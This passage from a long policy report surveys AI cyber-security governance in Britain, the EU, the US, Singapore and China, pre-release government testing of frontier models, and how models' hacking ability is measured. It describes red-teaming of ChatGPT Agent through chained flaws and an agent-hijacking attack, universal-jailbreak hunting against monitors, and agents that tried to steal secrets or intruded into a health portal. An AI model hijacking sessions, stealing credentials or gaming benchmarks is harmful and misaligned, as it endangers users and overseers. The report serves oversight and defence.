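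The bill has progressed slowly. It had not passed when the parliamentary session ended in April 2026, and the government carried it over to the next one, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). It reached the House of Lords in June. The government tabled its amendment on AI incidents there on 19 October, and MPs debated the bill in late November. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street was still promising to pass it.

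The amendment should help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagree about how far the amendment reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of such an incident, he said he might have to write to her. The secondary legislation will probably settle much of this, so a developer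 in California cannot yet know what it will have to hand over.

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are a weaker point. Narayan had promised to look at how organisations could identify and report them. Miller gives an example from his own company, HelmGuard, whose defences stopped an AI agent that tried to fetch secrets from live systems. Because nothing was stolen, reporting this would be voluntary under the bill as he describes it. Airlines and hospitals have long collected reports of near misses because they are more common than disasters and people can learn many of the same lessons from them. A compulsory scheme could be tiresome, since agents make a lot of small mistakes, but it could reasonably start with attempts to steal passwords or get round a safety control.

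The bill also leaves out most of the government. This became awkward in late November, when attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that payments continued and that there was no evidence the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no numbers, and some of the rise may come from victims who have learned to look for AI.

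Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government also promised to amend the bill again to commit itself to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services. A hospital would therefore have a legal deadline for reporting a serious attack, while the department that pays pensions would not yet have one.

The National Cyber Action Plan, which should join all this together, has not been published yet. It began as a national strategy due by the end of 2025. The government renamed it, postponed it in July when the previous prime minister resigned, and then missed a date in mid-November (Martin, 2026, *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*). On 1 December Downing Street set a new date of 9 December. Two days later, in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*,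 the Cabinet Office said only that the plan would appear later that month.

That announcement did reveal one of the plan's measures, which is that the government intends to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms to criminals who lock or steal their data. A hospital could no longer buy its records back, so its backups would matter more. Medium and large businesses would have to report ransomware attacks. The ban needs a separate law, the National Security Bill.

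According to the Cabinet Office, the autumn Budget allocated £154 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences, including £60 million for a national "Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents. The Budget also funds a new training centre in Manchester.

### The European plan and the people who must carry it out

The EU's Action Plan of 7 July 2026 has three pillars, each with three key actions. The first pillar covers testing frontier models and getting access to them, the second covers preparing European organisations for AI-powered attacks, and the third covers building European technology.

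| Pillar | Key action | Who leads | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A European capacity to evaluate models | Commission | 2027 |
| 1 | A blueprint for structured access | Commission, with ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
| 1 | A secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 |
| 2 | Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI in defence | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 |
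| 2 | Better tools and rules for handling vulnerabilities | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| 2 | A pilot campaign to repair open-source software | ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
| 3 | A "Grand Challenge" to develop AI that helps repair flaws | Commission | Last quarter of 2026 |
| 3 | Access to publicly funded computing power | Commission and member states | No date |
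| 3 | Training for security staff | Commission, member states and industry | Last quarter of 2026 |

Five of the nine are due by the end of December 2026, so none of those was late on 4 December. ENISA and its partners have a start date but no end date for the guidance and the work on vulnerabilities. The plan creates no legal duties. The Commission thinks Europe already has the laws it needs and should apply them.

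The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information about a model, obtain access to it for evaluation, require measures to reduce its risks, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Under the code of practice for these models, providers must send the AI Office any reports they have from outside evaluators, so evidence from a voluntary test can reach a regulator.

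ENISA works mainly with the organisations that use technology. It publishes advice, runs the European vulnerability database and leads or supports much of the plan, but it cannot order a hospital to patch its computers. CERT-EU is the response team for the EU's own institutions, so it would help the Commission during an attack but would not usually help a hospital.

The hospital deals mostly with national authorities. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's security law for important services, they supervise operators and receive their incident reports. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and in July 2026 the Commission was still urging them to finish. The NIS Cooperation Group brings the national authorities together with the Commission and ENISA. The plan asks the group to revise its guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities and to help member states assess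 how prepared their infrastructure is. The Commission also encourages countries to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms, for vulnerability scans and automated break-in tests as well as emergencies.

The clearest operational change since the summer comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. If the maker of the hospital's firewall learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, the company must now send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and then a final report, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. It sends them through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA. American and British manufacturers must do the same if they sell the firewall in the EU. The maker of the hospital's scanners does not have to report under the act, because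 medical devices have their own rules.

The reporting deadlines predate AI models that can find thousands of flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects that companies may struggle to investigate and report so many in time, and that ENISA may struggle to process the reports. The reporting duty covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting, so reports need not rise as fast as discoveries, but they will if attackers obtain the same models. The Center also warns that developers could have to go through similar procedures twice if access and evaluation schemes differ from the American ones.

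Funding limits the third pillar. The Commission counts about €200 million in EU funding for AI-based security tools and the security of AI under the budget that ends in 2027. It estimates that Europe's own frontier models would need hundreds of billions, most of it from private investors. Until Europe has such models, the AI Office will mostly supervise companies based elsewhere.

### Singapore and China

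Singapore concentrates more of the work in one agency. The head of its Cyber Security Agency is also the Commissioner of Cybersecurity. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2018, the commissioner designates critical computer systems, receives incident reports from their owners and, in a serious incident, can order someone to fix an affected computer. The agency also published guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024. The guidelines are voluntary, and the act deals with critical systems rather than AI developers, so even in Singapore the commissioner has more authority over a hospital that uses an AI model than over the company that developed the model.

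Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The same rules forbid people to pass unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. Because reporting is compulsory, the ministry should get a fuller list than an American clearinghouse that relies on voluntary reports. But a list of unpublished flaws is also useful to a government that wants to break into foreign networks, and companies cannot choose to withhold their reports.

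Agencies can share warnings more easily than powers. The NCSC and its counterparts in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have issued joint advice on AI agents. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* highlights their warning that these agents can misread instructions, and that investigators may struggle to work out when and how something went wrong.

### Who is in charge at two in the morning?

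Critics of these arrangements argue that when many bodies share a job, each can assume that another is doing it. The American order gives this argument some support, since the adviser with "cyber" in the job title leads none of the main tasks. In Britain three ministers jointly lead the search for flaws in government systems, and the security minister separately leads a programme to strengthen defences across government. According to Martin, a House of Lords committee concluded in November that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including foreign cyberattacks.

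Governments divide the work differently. Burnham's committee puts one person in charge, at least of AI policy. The White House spreads the work out, citing national security problems that require many departments to coordinate. In July, a British minister defended the bill's narrow scope by calling it a targeted measure for the most essential services, according to the parliamentary record on Westminster Brief. The Commission prefers to use existing networks and laws rather than create a new command.

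There are good reasons to keep some of these jobs separate. A developer may be more willing to show an unreleased model to testers who cannot fine it, and a hospital may call for help sooner if the responders are not its regulator. Merging everything into one agency could discourage both. The merger would also take years, while the models change every few months.

The division works less well in an emergency. In its assessment of 2025 and 2026, published in November, ENISA rated the threat to the EU as substantial and found that many organisations remained vulnerable. It asked for stronger operational capabilities in emergencies, better systems for sharing intelligence and a common understanding of the threats, so that countries can respond to a crisis together, according to TechCentral.ie. These requests came four months after an Action Plan that relies heavily on cooperation among the same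 bodies, and they suggest that ENISA, which sees more of this cooperation than most, does not think it is good enough yet. But ENISA proposes to strengthen the existing bodies and the links between them.

AI agents make the gaps worse because the developer and the victim may report to different authorities, or to none. An emergency plan is also little help until someone detects the incident. An OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that the intrusion took months to detect and disclose.

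If someone notices a foreign developer's agent moving through a hospital's network, the hospital can disconnect its own machines and call the NCSC, CISA or a national response team, which can advise it and try to reach the developer. Ordering the developer to stop the agent is harder. Executive Order 14409 does not provide that power. The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but that is a regulatory procedure and may take longer than the attack. In September, British ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems, according to Howse.

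An amendment to the British bill proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, would go further and let the government shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk, Computer Weekly reported. The theft of one hospital's records would be unlikely to meet that test. Even if it did, the agent might be running in a data centre in Texas, which a British minister would have no power to shut down.

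## How do governments examine frontier models before release?

Suppose an American company has trained a model that writes exploits better than anything on sale. It plans to give the model to vetted defenders on 1 March and sell it to everyone from 1 June. Before then, it can show the model to CAISI under a written agreement, to the NSA and other agencies under Executive Order 14409, and to AISI in London, but it can also refuse all three. It has less choice in the European Union, where the Commission can demand access to the model.

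| Route | What the developer hands over | When | Who tests | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreement | The model, often with reduced safeguards or none | Before and after release | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The developer decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | The model, under secrecy rules | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding whether the model is covered | The developer decides |
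| AISI agreement | The model, and sometimes unfinished safeguards and internal documents | During development and after release | AISI | The developer decides |
| EU AI Act | A report on the model, and access to the model on request | Access whenever the Commission requests it | The developer, outside evaluators and potentially the AI Office | The Commission can require changes, fine the developer or restrict the model |

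### CAISI's agreements with five developers

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, examine major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements, which were memoranda of understanding, as not legally binding.

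Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Neither announcement mentions Meta.

The company in the example would probably give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, as developers often do. Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses every request to do so, and a thief who stole the weights could remove the refusals anyway. CAISI's staff would test the model, perhaps on classified systems, and experts from other agencies could join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that works on AI and national security. CAISI would then share its findings with the company and within government. The agreements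 support "voluntary product improvements", so the company would decide what to do about a bad result.

CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models not yet available outside the developer. The total also appears to include tests of models already on sale, but NIST does not give a breakdown.

The best-documented case involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. With help from ChatGPT Agent, they found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the customer on any website where the customer had logged in. The staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined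 the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. Early access had helped the testers prepare, but the fix apparently came after launch, when customers were already using the product.

### Thirty days before what?

Executive Order 14409 sets up a separate process that deals only with cyber capability. If a company asks whether its model is covered, officials test the model on a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether it is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a company cannot insist on seeing its own result.

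The order sets out no further steps for a model that falls below the threshold. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it, under rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk from insiders.

Accounts of the timing differ. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes the order as a request that companies share previews before they release models to the public. The text of the White House order specifies that the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". In the example, that window opens on 30 January and closes when the vetted defenders get the model on 1 March. If the 30 days ran up to the public release instead, the window would open on 2 May, two months after the defenders had started work.

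The order leaves the three months between March and June to the company. It does not address a developer that releases a model to everyone at once, without giving trusted partners early access. Presumably the 30 days would then end on the day of the public release, since the partners would get the model that day too.

"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a company could give officials access to its model for only three days and still meet the wording. The order does not require the company to remove the model's safeguards first, or say what officials should do if they find the model alarming. Because the order rules out any licensing requirement, the NSA's designation leads to a request for access but not to a ban.

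Officials may mainly want time to protect their own networks. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, cites a senior US official who said the White House wants to examine new models and secure American systems before the companies share the models with American partners. Thirty days is enough to find some flaws in government software and patch the worst, but many hospitals would still be waiting for patches from their suppliers.

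### The framework of August 2026

The order left the details to a voluntary framework that agencies were to design with developers. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of what models can do in an attack.

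The White House published little else. It would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the measures used in the tests were also secret. More than a month later, the administration had still not released the document, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The framework may well settle whether developers must remove safeguards and what happens after an alarming result, but outsiders cannot check this.

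Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read the review rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company can therefore prepare for a review that its smaller rivals know nothing about. Excluding open-source developers is also odd on security grounds, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot withdraw them later and so has the most to gain from an early warning. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the rules.

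Participation in the framework may not be fully voluntary. Shortly before the framework was finished, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed this among the unanswered questions. The law does not compel companies to take part, but the government is a large customer and can put pressure on them in other ways. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". That dispute was not about testing, but a developer would probably consider it when deciding whether to decline an invitation from the NSA.

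### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and to stop them from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

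The Accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. The auditor's job is to check the company's controls, not to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

None of these promises gives CAISI or the NSA a role. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Logan Koepke of Upturn, an American civil rights group, asks what government testing is for if companies are also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outsiders. The administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in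 which the signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### What AISI gets from developers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also works under voluntary agreements, but its work can begin much earlier in a model's development. AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks and to help the companies make their systems more secure.

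OpenAI's account of its work with AISI in 2025 shows how much access a willing developer can give testers. The work examined safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm, but testers could examine safeguards against hacking in much the same way. From May, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards and versions of its models with some of the usual restrictions removed. It shared its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that testers could attack the others separately, and stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts.

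AISI's staff looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that defeat the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. Whenever they found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the staff attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to repair parts of the product, change how it enforced its rules and retrain some of the software that detects dangerous content. One set of repairs closed gaps that let harmful material in or out without triggering the monitoring.

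OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, while this work was going on. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

This is the clearest case of government testing changing what a company released, although the account comes from OpenAI. The work took at least two months, twice the longest period in the American order. In 30 days, officials can more easily measure a model's capability than find a weakness in its safeguards, wait for a repair and attack the repaired version.

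Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship with the US and UK governments that began with consultations and grew into access at several stages of development. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the testers worked with early safeguards and internal security information, and that their findings influenced Anthropic's defences.

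Neither company's account mentions a release that a government test delayed or stopped. The British arrangement also depends on developers continuing to cooperate. In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was limiting that model to American organisations after the White House asked developers to let US officials test first.

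### What the Commission can demand

In Europe, the AI Act first requires the company itself to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk that people will use the model for cyberattacks. If the company has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, it must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model and any reports from those evaluators.

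With advice from a panel of scientists, the AI Office considers whether the company has identified the risks and done enough about them. If the report is unconvincing, the Commission can run its own evaluation, require further safeguards and ultimately fine the company or have the model recalled. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million.

These powers, in force since 2 August 2026, make the European route very different from the other three. A developer can disregard AISI's findings, but it risks losing the European market if it disregards the AI Office's. However, the powers in the European Commission's action plan do not include approving a model before release, so a developer could start selling one before hearing from the AI Office. A recall is also of limited use once people have downloaded a model's weights.

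The Commission has more legal power than testing capacity. It acknowledges in its action plan that most of the leading firms that test models before release are based outside the EU. It will propose criteria for qualifying evaluators under the code and invite bids to set up a European evaluation capacity, which is due in 2027 and must cover cybersecurity. This body would test models and their safety measures, give developers the option of a European evaluator, and warn officials about new dangers. It would not certify that a model complies with the law. Until it exists, developers may well hire American or British firms for the evaluations they need under the code.

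### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to what OpenAI gave AISI. A regulator can demand a model, but it might not know that a company has a prototype safeguard worth examining, or think to ask for a monitoring model's reasoning. A company compelled by law may hand over only what is required and send lawyers to the meetings. Voluntary work can also be fast, as the one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent shows. OpenAI argues that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before release. The company has an interest in an arrangement it is free to leave, but the repairs support its argument.

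Testers depend on the developer's goodwill. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a power imbalance between private evaluators and the AI companies they assess, as well as possible conflicts of interest. The Associated Press points out that large developers can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. Government testers don't rely on developers' fees, but under a voluntary agreement they still rely on developers for access to the model. When Anthropic did not send Mythos 5.1, AISI could not demand it. Its staff might find the same problems later, but only after the period when a developer can most easily change its safeguards.

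In November 2026 two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make testing compulsory in the United States. Developers would have to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so its review would go beyond the cyber benchmark in the order.

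The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. However, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. This exception would stop an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because the testers were short of staff.

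CAISI's funding and legal status suggest that this is a real risk. The administration recently renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, which is about an eighth of AISI's budget and about a twentieth of the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. That budget has to cover the staff and computing time for every test. The centre also has no permanent legal basis, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress.

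CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration removed Collin Burns four days after he started the job in April 2026. He had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take it, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his links to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now the acting director.

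Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre would gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could happen, but CAISI may find it harder to persuade other governments that its results are neutral if its staff answer to the White House. Making tests compulsory would not protect them from political interference, and might make interference more tempting, because a result could then delay a product worth billions.

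Gottheimer argues that outside firms cannot replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. To get around the clearance problem, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already do secret work for the government and do not depend on money from AI developers. The paper argues that the current process leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake, because the NSA's director helps set the secret threshold and also decides which models cross it. Under the proposal, cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

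Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. The federation's proposal would keep the questions secret but let an extra assessor check the marking. The federation considers the added time and expense manageable, but thirty days would probably leave little time for the extra check.

Any threshold also depends on tests that are still fairly crude. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, thinks the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to groups of agents. If the tests are unreliable, a compulsory pass mark could hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous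 one through.

This is a strong argument against making release depend on a single score, but a much weaker one against compulsory access, because a tester who is unsure what the results mean needs more time with the model. Congress could require developers to hand over their models without giving the NSA the power to block a release. In the example, officials would then have the model by 30 January even if the company did not want to cooperate, and could warn hospitals and software makers about coming threats. The company could still release the model on 1 March even if officials found something alarming.

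A tester that cannot block a release can still publish what it finds. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which the US government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. CAISI used to publish reports on how safely some AI systems performed but stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Some results should stay secret, because a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. A short public summary would carry much less risk, and would give a hospital choosing between two AI assistants information beyond the developers' claims.

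## How is a model's ability to attack computer systems measured?

To break into a hospital's network, a model has to know how the software works, find a flaw, write an exploit, and then keep working for hours on computers it has never seen. Some tests measure one of these abilities, and others measure several. More realistic tests take longer to build and run.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a quiz, in which testers ask what a network protocol does or why a piece of code is unsafe, and a computer marks the answers. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge needed for harder tasks. A good score means less, because the answers are in textbooks and a model can recite them without being able to use them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute started with chat-based questions in 2023 and moved to harder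 tests as models improved.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model must solve one security puzzle to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". It might have to decode a badly encrypted message or get past the login page of a small website. AISI has 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit a technical person who is new to security, and the hardest, the expert tasks, usually require ten or more years of experience. In December 2025 AISI reported that models succeeded at about half of the second-level tasks, compared with under 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

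These tasks are easy to mark, but each tests only one skill. Each puzzle is also guaranteed to have a solution, which an attacker in a hospital's network can't assume.

Tests on real code are less artificial. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Testers give the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. The model then builds the most powerful exploit it can and earns credit for 16 results that range from reaching the faulty code to running an attacker's program. The patch shows where the flaw is, so the test does not measure the model's ability to find flaws.

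OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The flaws in the benchmark were already public, so the model might have learned some of the answers in training. OpenAI made a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still ran its own code far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. Memory alone cannot explain its use of those two, but this account comes from OpenAI, which sells the model.

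The security company Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category. Because no flaws are planted, when a model finds nothing in a program, the testers may not know whether it missed a flaw or there was none to find.

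The most realistic of these tests take place on a cyber range, where the model has to combine many steps into a complete attack. They show whether a model can plan, recover from mistakes and use what it learned on one computer to reach the next. When a model gets stuck, the testers often can't tell whether it lacked the security skill for that step or lost track of a long task.

### Time horizons

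Scores on a fixed set of tasks become less useful as models approach 100%. Researchers therefore also estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR, a research non-profit, does this for software engineering, and AISI does it for its short cyber tasks.

A common way to estimate the horizon is to assume that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

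P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time in minutes. The number a describes how well the model does on very short tasks, and b describes how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At an 80% chance of success, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The expression a − b log₂ t is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it must equal ln 4. Rearranging gives the 80% horizon:

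log₂ t = (a − ln 4) / b

Suppose that a is 4.2 and b is 0.7. At an 80% chance of success, the log odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂ t is (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.7, or about 4, and t is about 16 minutes. At a 50% chance, the log odds are zero, so log₂ t is 4.2 / 0.7, or 6, and t is 64 minutes. The model's horizon t therefore depends on how reliable the model has to be.

These values of a and b are invented, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means that the model would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's and the model can use 2.5 million tokens on each. The model itself may take more or less time.

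In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate (2.8 times) and 94 minutes at the faster one (5.9 times).

The faster estimate depends on a small number of models, so AISI recalculated it leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. Other researchers' results give similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's results that software horizons doubled every 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers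 find*. The exact rate is uncertain, but these estimates all fall between four and six months.

Later models were too capable for AISI's tasks to measure precisely. The longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit. When a model never fails on the longest tasks, the results don't show how long a task must be before it would fail, so the top of the curve is mostly guesswork. AISI could say that both models had clearly exceeded the earlier trend, but not whether they had started a faster one.

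The human times are also rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Some tasks that humans finish quickly are difficult for models, and some that take humans a long time are easy for them, so a horizon of several hours does not mean that a model can do everything a security professional can do in that time.

### "The Last Ones"

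AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over and copying data out of it. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs, with an average of 22 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also solved "Cooling Tower", a range involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version got stuck in that range's ordinary office computers and didn't reach the industrial part.

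By July, four publicly released models had finished the range, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best of them finished it in 7 of 10 runs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in 1 of 10.

The average number of steps a model completes can be misleading because, as TechInformed points out, later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that goes from step 8 to step 16 may therefore have improved less than one that goes from step 16 to step 24.

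Ten runs are also very few. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 0.36 ± 0.25 (11% to 60%) for 3 successes in 10, and 0.57 ± 0.26 (31% to 83%) for 6 in 10.

| Model on "The Last Ones" | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
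| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Best public model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap a great deal. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The doubling from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the later Mythos Preview is better, though it may well be, and its success on Cooling Tower supports this.

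### A harder range falls at once

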